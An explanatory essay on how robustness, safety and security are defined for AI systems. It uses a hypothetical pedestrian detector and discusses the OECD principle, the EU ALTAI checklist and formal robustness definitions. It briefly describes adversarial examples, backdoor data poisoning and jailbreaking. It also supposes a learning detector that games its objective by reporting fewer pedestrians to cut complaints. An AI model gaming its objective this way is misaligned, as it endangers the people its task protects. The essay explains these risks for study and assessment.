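# Defining robustness in AI systems and its relation to safety

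## The meanings of robustness, safety and security

Under a common definition, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is robust when it is secure against attack and works correctly under normal conditions, meaning the inputs and surroundings for which its designers built and tested it. The section on robustness and performance in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) similarly covers protection from tampering, accurate outputs and reliable operation across varied inputs. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Robustness* likewise requires that a self-driving car behave correctly in any situation it encounters and that its makers protect it from attackers. "Any situation" covers much more than "normal conditions", and much of the disagreement over the word "robustness" starts with this difference. In its broad sense, robustness is how well a system keeps working acceptably when conditions change or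 someone attacks it.

A car might, for example, have a pedestrian detector, a program that locates people in camera images. The detector might work on clear days but miss people in fog, and a pattern printed on a shirt might make it miss someone in plain view. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warns of both kinds of problem in a brief on automated vehicles, which says that such vehicles may malfunction in natural conditions or after a cyber-attack, and so put lives at risk.

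The detector is a model, the component that learned from data, in this case labelled street scenes. The car is the system, which also includes the camera, the braking software, any other sensors, the safeguards and the people who drive or supervise it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, makes the same distinction in its glossary, which describes the model as the engine and the system as the model joined to other components to make a usable application. A model can fail without the whole system failing, so it helps to know which of the two a claim is about.

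Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, or another measure of correctness suited to the task. The share of correct outputs is a poor measure for a pedestrian detector. If 100 of 10,000 images show a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is right 99% of the time but useless. For such cases, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a public-sector guide from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, recommends giving more serious errors more weight, or using precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, and recall is the share of real pedestrians whom the detector reports. Reliability is consistent performance of the specified function over time. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians one month and 80% the next, on equally clear days, is unreliable, whatever its average.

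Fog can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 70% in fog, and that 2% of the pedestrians in the developers' images stand in fog. Recall on the test is then 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.70, or about 98.4%. If the car moves to a coast where 40% of pedestrians appear in fog, the same model's recall falls to 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 87.4%. Leslie traces the problem to the way most machine learning works: training fixes patterns from past data in the model's parameters, while the world keeps changing.

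The printed pattern is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered or constructed to make the model fail. In Leslie's examples, changing a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, leads a model to label a panda a gibbon, or a stop sign a speed limit sign, with very high confidence. An attacker can also tamper earlier with the data that developers use to train or test a model, which is called data poisoning. One form of data poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the detector fail when a trigger such as a particular sticker appears but lets it work normally otherwise.

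These failures can occur without injuring anyone. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some surroundings, such as a car moving at 50 km/h towards a person its detector has missed. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Security is protection of a system against deliberate interference, theft or misuse.

### Why the words overlap

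One wrong output can be a robustness failure, a security breach and a safety hazard at once. For example, a pedestrian detector might report an empty road while somebody is crossing it. On a clear day, with an ordinary pedestrian, an engineer would log an accuracy error. In fog, the same output counts as a robustness failure. If the pedestrian wears a pattern made to defeat the detector, it is both a robustness failure and a security breach. These labels depend on what caused the error. Whether it also creates a safety hazard depends on its consequences, which can differ completely between a parked car and a moving one with no second sensor and an inattentive driver.

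It can be hard to tell whether a failure was an attack or an accident. A shirt with a busy floral print might defeat the detector although its designer had never heard of adversarial examples. The camera image could be the same as in a deliberate attack, and only the intention behind the shirt would differ. In *Safety and Robustness*, an entry in the handbook of the European research network TAILOR, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues observe that work on adversarial attacks and data poisoning has blurred the old line between safety, which dealt with unintentional threats, and security, which dealt with intentional ones. They add that protecting the environment from a system also requires protecting the system from its environment.

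Sources also differ on what each term covers. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) collects several definitions of robustness from the research literature, including high accuracy in conditions absent from the training data, resistance to attack, and tolerance of wrong labels in that data. The pedestrian detector could meet any one of these definitions and fail the others. *Robustness*, a separate handbook entry by Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, assigns failure under normal operation to reliability, which removes half of the two-part definition. It also narrows the security half by excluding break-ins that expose private data without disturbing the system's operation. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), uses "reliability" for a model's capacity to avoid failures from edge cases or malicious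 intent, which is roughly what other authors call robustness.

Documents also differ in how they group these concepts. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) groups safety with robustness, while *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, groups it with security.

Some of this is only a matter of labels, but the two-part definition has a more substantial problem. If the designers listed fog among the normal conditions, a missed pedestrian in fog counts against the detector. If they left fog out, neither half of the definition covers the failure, because fog is then neither a normal condition nor an attack. Read literally, the definition would let a manufacturer call the detector robust by declaring it a product for clear weather only and defending it against printed patterns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus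 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* closes this gap by calling for a system to keep behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. Its example of an adversarial input is jailbreaking, in which users of chat systems find wordings that get a model to produce harmful text against its developer's intentions.

### The argument from non-robust to unsafe

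The plain case for linking the two properties runs as follows.

1. Tests show how a system behaves under the conditions that the testers chose.
2. In use, the system meets other conditions, and sometimes attackers.
3. A system that lacks robustness may fail there, in ways that nobody saw in testing.
4. Where the system's outputs control something dangerous, such a failure can cause harm.

So a system that lacks robustness, in a dangerous role, may be unsafe.

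The claim about tests is hard to deny as worded, but results often carry over to similar conditions to some extent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures and will probably work on colour ones too. If it is shown a fish, however, it has no right answer to give. CSET points out that people cannot always foresee which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model. An engineer's confidence that light drizzle is close enough to dry weather is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform. The difficulty of foreseeing such differences also supports the claim that failures in use can come as a surprise.

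The claim that use brings other conditions and attackers can be disputed, because operators can restrict use. A shuttle that runs only in clear weather, inside a fenced site, may never meet fog or a hostile pedestrian. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for building a safety case, allows developers to argue along these lines. In its example of a system that detects railway tracks, they may argue that adversarial attacks are not relevant to the use in question. But the method also requires a strategy for finding new, unknown conditions that could degrade performance. Restrictions also have to work in practice, so a car that must stop in fog needs a dependable way to detect it.

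The step from failure to harm is more contentious still. When the detector fails, a radar may trigger the brakes, a low speed limit may allow a late stop, or an alert driver may step in. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of published research, describes a "fail-safe" process that a system can switch to when its AI is in an unusual situation and so more likely to fail. A car with such a safeguard can be acceptably safe even if its model is brittle. But the safeguard can also fail, or cause harm itself, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who is not there. The argument leaves open how much protection the safeguard gives, which depends on the particular car.

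The argument establishes only that a system without robustness may be unsafe. Calling the system unsafe also requires judging the risk unacceptable, which depends on how often the failure occurs, how bad the result is and who bears it. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* goes further than the argument allows by stating that AI systems must be robust under adversarial or unusual scenarios before they can be considered safe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act for themselves, makes the more careful claim that robustness is "often necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

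It seems right that safety often requires robustness, though part of the dispute is over whether the model or the whole system must be robust. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues count recovery as a form of robustness, so a system is robust to the extent that it limits the damage after a failure or hands over to a person when unsure. In their usage, the car with the radar is a robust system containing a model that is not robust. This makes it much easier to say that safety requires robustness, but the requirement no longer applies to the detector alone.

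The claim that robustness is not sufficient for safety is easier to defend. A car could detect every pedestrian in all weather and still be dangerous if its designers had programmed the braking software to react too late. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* classes such errors as specification problems, in which the objective or the constraints do not match what people intended, and lists them separately from robustness problems.

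### The OECD principle and the Turing Institute guide

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by an organisation of 38 countries, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and is not legally binding. Its principle 1.4 applies one test to robustness, security and safety: that systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. This wording covers both fog and the printed pattern, so the principle applies without anyone having to decide what kind of failure has occurred. However, it gives little help to an engineer who wants to know which property to measure.

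The OECD's commentary *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. It calls the three issues interlinked, giving the example of a connected car made unsafe by poor digital security. It refers to existing law, such as consumer protection law, for the meaning of "unreasonable", and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. The principle also calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which implies that some failures will not be prevented.

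In Leslie's guide, safety is the goal, and accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are the four technical objectives that serve it. Robustness here means that a system works reliably and accurately under harsh conditions. Leslie's long list of such conditions includes attackers, mistakes by the people who implement the system, and harmful ways of achieving its objective that a system learns by trial and error. The last of these would fit more naturally under specification in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

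The hierarchy is clear at the top but less clear lower down. Leslie discusses changing data and brittleness in unfamiliar situations as risks to accuracy and reliability, and adversarial attack and data poisoning as risks to security and robustness. Fog would then threaten the detector's reliability, while the printed pattern would threaten its robustness. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues adopted Leslie's definition of robustness word for word, but their handbook treats brittleness in unfamiliar situations as a failure of robustness, which would make fog a threat to robustness too.

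### Four positions

Law, standards and engineering commonly treat these terms in four ways. The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary self-assessment published in July 2020, combines robustness and safety in one requirement, which also covers security, accuracy and reliability. In much machine learning research and in technical standards, robustness means stable performance under stated changes, which one can measure without considering whether anyone would be harmed. Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements for high-risk systems. System safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and a model's robustness as one contribution to it.

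## How the EU Assessment List joins robustness and safety

ALTAI is the last of three documents in which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence set out what the EU should mean by trustworthy AI. The European Commission created the group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and ALTAI in July 2020. None of them is binding. The draft had separate requirements for robustness and safety. The final guidelines and ALTAI combine them into "Technical Robustness and Safety", the second of seven requirements. The other six cover human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

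### From two requirements to one

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements alphabetically, with robustness eighth and safety ninth. Robust algorithms had to be secure and reliable, deal with errors or inconsistencies at every stage of a system's life, and cope with wrong results. The group divided robustness into reliability and reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack, and a fallback plan for when a system fails or its output is uncertain, such as stopping or handing over to a person. Safety meant that a system does what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment.

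These definitions already overlapped, because a system that does what it is supposed to do is hard to distinguish from a reliable one, and coping with wrong results is a large part of avoiding harm. The definition of safety also left out people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. ALTAI uses the word "subjects" for people whom a system affects, and includes a question on whether developers have informed subjects as well as users of the risks.

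The group went from ten requirements to seven by joining four pairs and adding a new one on societal and environmental well-being. Besides robustness and safety, it joined privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with design for all, and human oversight with respect for human autonomy. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smuha, the group's coordinator, explains several other changes that followed a public consultation with over 500 comments, such as separating legal duties from ethical ones and adding a section on trade-offs. Smuha gives no reason for joining robustness and safety. Since the group joined four pairs at once, it most likely wanted to simplify the list. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, called the final framework "more streamlined"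 than the draft. Nothing in Smuha's account suggests that the group had settled whether robustness is a part of safety or a means to it.

The fallback plan appears under a different heading in each document. The draft guidelines put it under robustness. The final guidelines, as Smuha lists their parts, group it with general safety, and ALTAI groups it with reliability and reproducibility. Each placement makes sense, because a car that stops when its camera fails is both handling a fault and protecting the people around it.

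### The case for a single requirement

The guidelines derive their requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a page of guidance from an EU-funded research project, quotes the passage in which the expert group links technical robustness to the prevention of harm. Developers should take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". The same should hold if a system's surroundings change, or if people or other AI systems interact with it adversarially.

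The reasoning seems to be that people have the same interest in not being hit by a car whether the cause is fog, a worn sensor or an attacker. A developer with a duty to prevent harm has to deal with all of these causes, which is a good reason to consider them together.

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, bases its introduction to the robustness and safety requirement on two further terms. Dependability is "the ability to deliver services that can justifiably be trusted", and resilience is "robustness when facing changes". The introduction also softens the group's earlier wording on harm. The 2019 text called for "preventing unacceptable harm" and for protecting people's physical and mental integrity. ALTAI's introduction omits the sentence on integrity and refers to preventing harm "where possible", which replaces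 a limit, however vague, with a requirement that developers only do what they can.

The questions give a better reason for treating robustness and safety together than this introduction does. Those on attack, accuracy and reliability all begin with whether a failure of that kind could have critical or damaging consequences, and two of the three mention human safety. The developer of a system that sorts holiday photographs can answer "no" to the accuracy question and move on, but the maker of a pedestrian detector cannot. The group thus treats each technical property as important to the extent that losing it could cause harm.

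There is also a practical argument for assessing robustness and safety together. Suppose a car brakes whenever its detector has low confidence in what it detects, as a precaution in fog. An attacker who learns of this rule could make the car brake hard on a motorway with a roadside poster that confuses the detector, without needing to hide a pedestrian from it. A safety engineer thinking about fog might approve the rule, and a security engineer worried about hidden pedestrians might never look at it. They would be more likely to notice the problem if they filled in the same part of the form.

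The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that summarises the guidelines, goes further, calling resilience, security, safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility "the only way" to ensure that unintentional harm can be minimised and prevented. This claim is too strong, because a fence that keeps people off a shuttle's track prevents harm however badly the shuttle's detector performs.

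### The four groups of questions

ALTAI's second requirement has 21 main questions and 12 follow-up questions, most of which are yes-or-no questions. The answers below are from an imaginary company that makes the pedestrian detector and sells it as part of a car's emergency braking system.

The questions on resilience to attack and security mainly address the risk of deliberate interference. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks how exposed the system is to cyber-attacks, whether it has a cybersecurity certificate, and whether anyone has "red-teamed" it, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. The group also asks about data poisoning, model evasion (using adversarial examples such as the printed pattern), and model inversion. The question describes model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, but ALTAI's glossary describes it as inferring information about the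 training data. These are different attacks, and it is unclear which one the group meant.

The company would have to say that its detector is quite exposed, since anyone can put on a printed shirt without touching the car's computers. Poisoning is possible if the company buys labelled street scenes from contractors without checking them. Inversion in the glossary's sense might reveal the faces of people in those scenes, which would harm their privacy but not cause a crash. To answer "yes" on red-teaming, the company could dress dummies in various patterns and drive at them on a test track. The group also asks how long users will receive security updates. If the company promises ten years and the cars last fifteen, the cars could go without updates for their last five years.

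The general safety questions concern harm from any cause. Developers have to define risks, ways of measuring them and levels of risk for each use of the system. The company might count missed pedestrians and needless emergency stops per million kilometres, with different limits for towns and motorways. Developers also have to identify threats from design faults, technical faults such as a dirty lens, and environmental conditions such as fog. The group also asks about misuse, such as a driver reading messages because the car will brake anyway.

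Other questions in this group concern the whole car. Developers must assess how far critical decisions depend on the AI system's stable and reliable behaviour, and say whether they have planned for faults, for instance by adding a duplicate or a parallel system. If a radar can trigger the brakes by itself, the car depends less on the detector. Developers could also answer "yes" if they had added a second copy of the same detector. That copy would help if one computer broke down, but in fog both copies would probably miss the same person. The answer is therefore of little use unless one knows what the second system is. Developers are also expected to have a way of deciding when a change to the system calls for a new review. Retraining the model or changing the camera should call for one.

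Under accuracy, the main risk is that wrong outputs do damage. The group asks whether the data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment where the system will work. A company would be most likely to discover the fog problem through this question, before anyone got hurt. If its images included few foggy scenes, it might truthfully answer "yes" for its home town but would have to answer "no" for a foggy coast, and it would notice this only if somebody asked where its customers drive.

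The Assessment List notes in a footnote that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications, and suggests monitoring false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Suppose one pedestrian detector has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.80, and another has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.99. Both have an F1 score of about 0.88, but the first misses 20 of every 100 pedestrians, while the second misses one and a fifth of its reports are false alarms. The advice is sound, but the company still has to decide which of these detectors is good enough to sell.

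Another accuracy question is whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions it was built on. For example, pedestrians who learn that cars stop for them may start to cross sooner, and in places where nobody crossed when the company collected its images.

The last group covers reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility. The risk is that a system behaves inconsistently, or fails without anyone having prepared for it. To test reproducibility, the company could replay the same footage and check that the detector reports the same people. For reliability, it needs testing, logging and a process for checking that the system meets its goals. The High-Level Expert Group on AI adds in a footnote that performance metrics are an abstraction of a system's actual behaviour, and suggests also monitoring something specific to the application. The company could record every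 time a driver braked for a person the detector had not reported.

The group then asks whether developers have "tested failsafe fallback plans to address AI system errors of whatever origin". The phrase "of whatever origin" captures most of the case for a joint requirement, since a good plan should work after an attack, a fault or a change in the weather. Another question concerns outputs with a low confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the output is to be correct. The company might have the car slow to 20 km/h and alert the driver whenever confidence drops, and might test this in artificial fog. This plan works only if confidence drops when something is wrong. As Leslie's panda and gibbon case showed, an adversarial example can produce a wrong answer with very high confidence, so a plan that works in fog might never start when someone wears the printed pattern.

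Finally, developers must say whether the system keeps learning while in use, and whether it might then find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". The company can answer "no", because its detector changes only when engineers update it. If the detector learned from drivers' complaints about needless braking, it might reduce complaints by reporting fewer pedestrians.

Some questions that matter for the car's safety appear under other requirements. Human oversight covers the stop button and users' over-reliance on the system. Fairness covers testing for particular groups of people, which might show that the detector often misses wheelchair users. Accountability covers a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. A company that filled in only the second requirement, the joint one on robustness and safety, would miss all of these questions.

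### What completing the list yields

The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a team including developers, data scientists, front-line staff, lawyers and managers complete the list. Organisations can do this on paper or through a web tool. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reprints the Commission's statement that users of the tool could assess their own adherence to the guidelines and "receive guidance for improvement".

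The list is a self-assessment with recommendations. For the second requirement, it sets no numerical thresholds, such as a highest acceptable rate of missed pedestrians or a minimum amount of red-teaming. The imaginary company could answer "yes" to the question on red-teaming after testing one shirt for one afternoon. The group intended organisations to take the elements that suit their system and add others. When ALTAI appeared, Inside Privacy pointed out that there was no certification scheme companies could use to show that they followed it.

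The High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, says that ALTAI helps assess whether a system complies with the seven requirements. But in ALTAI's own disclaimer, the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with them. The 2019 trial version carried a similar warning about the law, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes: "Compliance with this assessment list is not evidence of legal compliance". A completed list shows a buyer that the company answered the questions, which is weaker evidence than a test or an outside audit.

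### The 2019 pilot and later use

In the 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI promised to try out its questions on four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The autonomous driving trial would have produced a list suited to a system very like the pedestrian detector. According to Smuha, the group could not run the trials by its March 2019 deadline and persuaded the European Commission to run a pilot instead. The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, partly for the pilot.

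The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, using a trial version of the list in the final guidelines. Organisations could give feedback through two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, or share their experience on an online forum, the European AI Alliance. The group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the ALTAI page in the European Commission's *AI HLEG* series.

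ALTAI is the main result. It has more specific questions on security than the 2018 draft, including questions on the named attacks, red-teaming and the duration of updates, but it omits some useful ones. The draft asked what would happen if the system gave wrong results or became unavailable, and whether the organisation had set thresholds that would trigger its fallback plan. ALTAI asks only for tested plans and "governance procedures" to trigger them. It does not report the feedback on each question, so readers cannot tell whether the pilot led to any particular change in the second requirement. Seven members of the group revised that part in depth, including members from France's cybersecurity agency and from Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries.

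The pilot was a reasonable way to find out whether organisations could use the list. It could not show whether the list makes systems safer or more robust, because none of its channels compared systems whose developers had used the list with those whose developers had not. The organisations that answered the questionnaires had chosen to register for the pilot, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

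The joint heading has since appeared in other guidance. For example, PANELFIT's *Checklist* on technical robustness and safety adapts the 2019 trial version of the list for its own readers.

### Objections and replies

One complaint is that the group uses "robust" for too many things. In the final guidelines and in ALTAI, robustness is one of three components of trustworthy AI, alongside lawfulness and ethics. It has a technical side and a social side, which means taking due account of the context in which a system operates. "Technical Robustness" is also half the title of the second of seven requirements, and one question within that requirement uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) treats all seven requirements as making up the ethical and robust parts of trustworthy AI, so robustness in the broad sense could extend as far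 as privacy or fairness. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation whose representative, Catelijne Muller, co-led the work on ALTAI. A company that advertised a detector as "robust under the EU guidelines" could mean any of these senses.

The group could reply that the word "technical" separates the requirement from the broader idea of robustness, and that it was writing a checklist, not a dictionary. This clears up the worst of the confusion, but it still doesn't tell readers what technical robustness is, because ALTAI's introduction explains it partly through resilience, and then explains resilience as robustness when facing changes.

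Safety has the opposite problem, because ALTAI never defines it, and the glossary has no entry for safety or security. The draft defined safety and included a question about which definition developers were using and how they measured it. ALTAI omits both. SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a news item from a British association for technology law, describes the joint requirement in almost the same words the draft used for robustness alone. This suggests that safety lost more in the merger than robustness did.

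The general safety questions require developers to define risks and risk levels for each use. This may be more useful than a general definition, because people will accept a different level of risk from a shuttle at walking pace than from a car on a motorway. But two companies can both report that they have dealt with safety while applying limits that buyers cannot compare.

ALTAI's definition of reliability is also unusual. In the glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI expects a reliable system to handle novel inputs too, meaning ones not used in training or testing. Many researchers would call that robustness. A detector that performs consistently in clear air but misses many pedestrians in fog its developers never planned for is reliable in the usual sense but not in ALTAI's. A supplier and a buyer could sign a contract for a "reliable" detector and learn only after an accident that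 they meant different things by the word.

Several of ALTAI's questions bear indirectly on conditions such as fog, through environmental threats, representative data and the "specific contexts or conditions" that affect reproducibility. But none plainly calls for testing the system on inputs unlike those it learned from. That demand appears only in the glossary, which a busy team may never read.

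The most important practical objection is that a single heading can hide a weakness. Suppose the company marks itself out of five on each group of questions and gets one for attack and five for each of the other three. Its average for the requirement is four, even though a patterned shirt can defeat its detector. The expert group's best reply is that the questions remain separate, and that the heading is meant to make people consider the answers together, as with the braking rule that an attacker could exploit. This is convincing for the team that fills in the list, but it does not help a manager or customer who sees only one result per requirement. Reporting each group of questions separately would be a simple remedy. The EU AI Act later went further in this direction by naming accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity individually.

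Joining robustness and safety in one requirement also affects how organisations record conflicts. Under accountability, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether organisations document conflicts "between the 6 aforementioned requirements" or between ethical principles, and explain the trade-offs they made. If the company retrains its detector to resist printed patterns and the new version misses more ordinary pedestrians, both sides of the conflict fall under the same requirement. A company that read the question literally would have nothing to record. The group allows organisations to add their own questions, and a careful company would add one about conflicts within a single requirement.

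## Robustness as stable performance under stated changes

In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI explained resilience as robustness when facing changes, without naming the changes or saying how much performance a system may lose. Many machine learning researchers would call that explanation incomplete. In their usage, a pedestrian detector, for example, is robust in some respect, to some change, up to some limit. With these details, an engineer can test the claim without asking whether a failure would hurt anybody.

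### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, build a general definition of robustness from four parts. They begin with everyday speech, where people call a coffee machine robust if it generally works. The machine is the robustness target, the thing that should stay stable. But everyday speech doesn't specify the range of situations in which the machine should work, so it is unclear what would count against calling it robust.

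The definition therefore needs a modifier, the thing that might change. For the pedestrian detector, the target could be recall and the modifier could be the weather. Freiesleben and Grote treat the relation between them as causal, meaning that the target would stay roughly the same if someone changed the modifier. This can be true even if nobody makes the change. So a detector may be robust to fog even if it has never operated in fog, and performing without errors in a dry town does not show that it is.

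The domain is the set of changes that a robustness claim covers. Hardly anything stays stable under every possible change to a modifier that affects it. If the modifier has no effect, as with the colour of the car's seats, robustness is trivial. "Fog" is too vague to be a domain, but "any visibility above 50 metres" is specific enough. Lowering the limit to 20 metres would make the requirement harder to meet.

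Finally, the tolerance is how much the target is allowed to change. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much smaller tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Together, these parts give the definition. A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant change to the modifier, within the domain, moves the target by more than the tolerance. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, which is zero or more. The condition is then

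d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α, for every m in D.

The notation do(M) = m, from the study of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to the value m. The function d measures the distance between the target's original value and its new one. In the earlier example, the detector found 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 70% in fog, so d is 0.29. The detector is robust to that fog only for someone who would tolerate a drop of 29 percentage points in recall.

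Because the condition must hold "for every m in D", a single bad case within the domain defeats a claim of robustness, however rare that case is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its likelihood. Suppose a detector works on every day of the year except one with freezing fog. Its expected recall over the year barely drops, but it is not robust if the domain includes freezing fog. Rare conditions can still cause fatal accidents, which is a reason to favor the strict definition for safety.

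The scheme treats distribution shift and adversarial attack as the same relation with different domains. The target need not be performance. It could be a single prediction, or the explanation that a software tool gives for a prediction. Freiesleben and Grote say that in principle anything in the process of building and using a model can be a target or a modifier, provided that the modifier comes before the target. A scheme this wide excludes almost nothing, which is a fault only if one expects it to supply requirements. The maker of a pedestrian detector can use it to state a claim about fog, but must decide separately whether fog matters and how much loss of recall is acceptable. Those decisions usually depend on who might get hurt, so safety influences the choice of domain and tolerance even though the measurement itself does not include harm.

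### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Lost in Vagueness*, where they want companies to know what the EU AI Act expects of them. They start with a popular definition, that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, and ask which changes count as small and which output matters. Their answers depend on how the system is used.

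"Robustness of what" refers to the measure of performance that must stay stable. For a filter that selects harmless videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues prefer precision, because losing some good videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alerts and care more about recall. The choice of measure can determine whether a system counts as robust. As the ALTAI example showed, swapping precision and recall leaves the F1 score unchanged. If fog cut a pedestrian detector's recall from 0.99 to 0.80 and raised its precision from 0.80 to 0.99, its F1 score would stay the same even though it missed twenty times as many pedestrians.

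"Robustness to what" is the set of changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues reject instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague, because a model may cope with new data from its own field and fail entirely on data from another. They say the use case, the data and the type of model help to narrow the set. Images can be affected by blur and weather, for example, while text can contain typing errors and substituted words. In an example they take from Freiesleben and Grote, an attack that matters a great deal for a self-driving car may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

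Tamponi and colleagues' version is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's. The target is always performance and the changes are always to the input, so it would not cover a detector that loses accuracy when engineers move it to a cheaper chip. The narrower scope makes the two questions easier to ask a supplier. Tamponi and colleagues also use the questions to argue for standards specific to each field.

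### Two formal versions

Researchers who study adversarial examples often want a prediction to stay the same for all inputs close to a given one. Let f be the classifier and x an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values. Let x′ be any other input, d(x, x′) the distance between the two, and ε a positive number that fixes how close counts as close. The classifier is robust at x if

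f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ with d(x, x′) < ε.

Distance is often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the predicted label, the modifier is the image, the domain is every image within distance ε, and the tolerance is zero.

This version fits attacks that alter each pixel slightly. It fits fog poorly, because fog changes nearly every pixel and can put two pictures of the same street far apart. It also may not cover the printed shirt, which changes a small part of the image a lot.

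The formula also does not include the correct label. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) make this a principle in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*. They hold that robustness is "orthogonal to accuracy", so a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is always maximally robust. The detector that never reports a pedestrian would therefore get a perfect score. Tibo and colleagues accept this consequence deliberately, because they want to keep robustness and accuracy as separate quantities. They leave open whether improving one makes the other worse, which experiments would have to settle.

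They also define a softer measure, the probability that a random change to x leaves the label unchanged. This measure is reasonable for sensor noise but can mislead for attacks, because a detector that gives the same label after 99.9% of random changes still fails on the rest, and an attacker will search for those.

The other formal version concerns performance over many inputs. Let P be the distribution of inputs and correct answers in normal conditions, and Q the distribution after some change, such as the arrival of fog. Write A(P) and A(Q) for the classifier's accuracy on each, and τ for the largest acceptable loss. The classifier is robust to the change from P to Q if

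A(P) − A(Q) ≤ τ.

Under this definition, individual predictions may change as long as overall performance remains stable. If several changes are being considered, the condition must hold for each Q.

Tibo and colleagues prove a simple result that connects stable predictions with accuracy. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a on ordinary images, and some process then alters the images, changing the correct answer for at most a share η of them and the classifier's answer for a share δ. Accuracy on the altered images is at least a − η − δ, because the classifier can get an image wrong that it previously got right only if the correct answer or its own answer changed. For example, if a pedestrian detector has 98% accuracy, and artificial fog hides the pedestrian completely in 1% of images and changes the detector's answer in 5%, accuracy in that fog is at least 92%. Engineers can use this bound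 for fog that they add to existing images. It helps less with images from a new city, which are not altered versions of the old ones.

### "Under any circumstances"

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define robustness much more broadly. Their 2021 technical report on neural networks, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls an AI system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note adds that the report deals mainly with input data, but that the definition also covers hardware failure.

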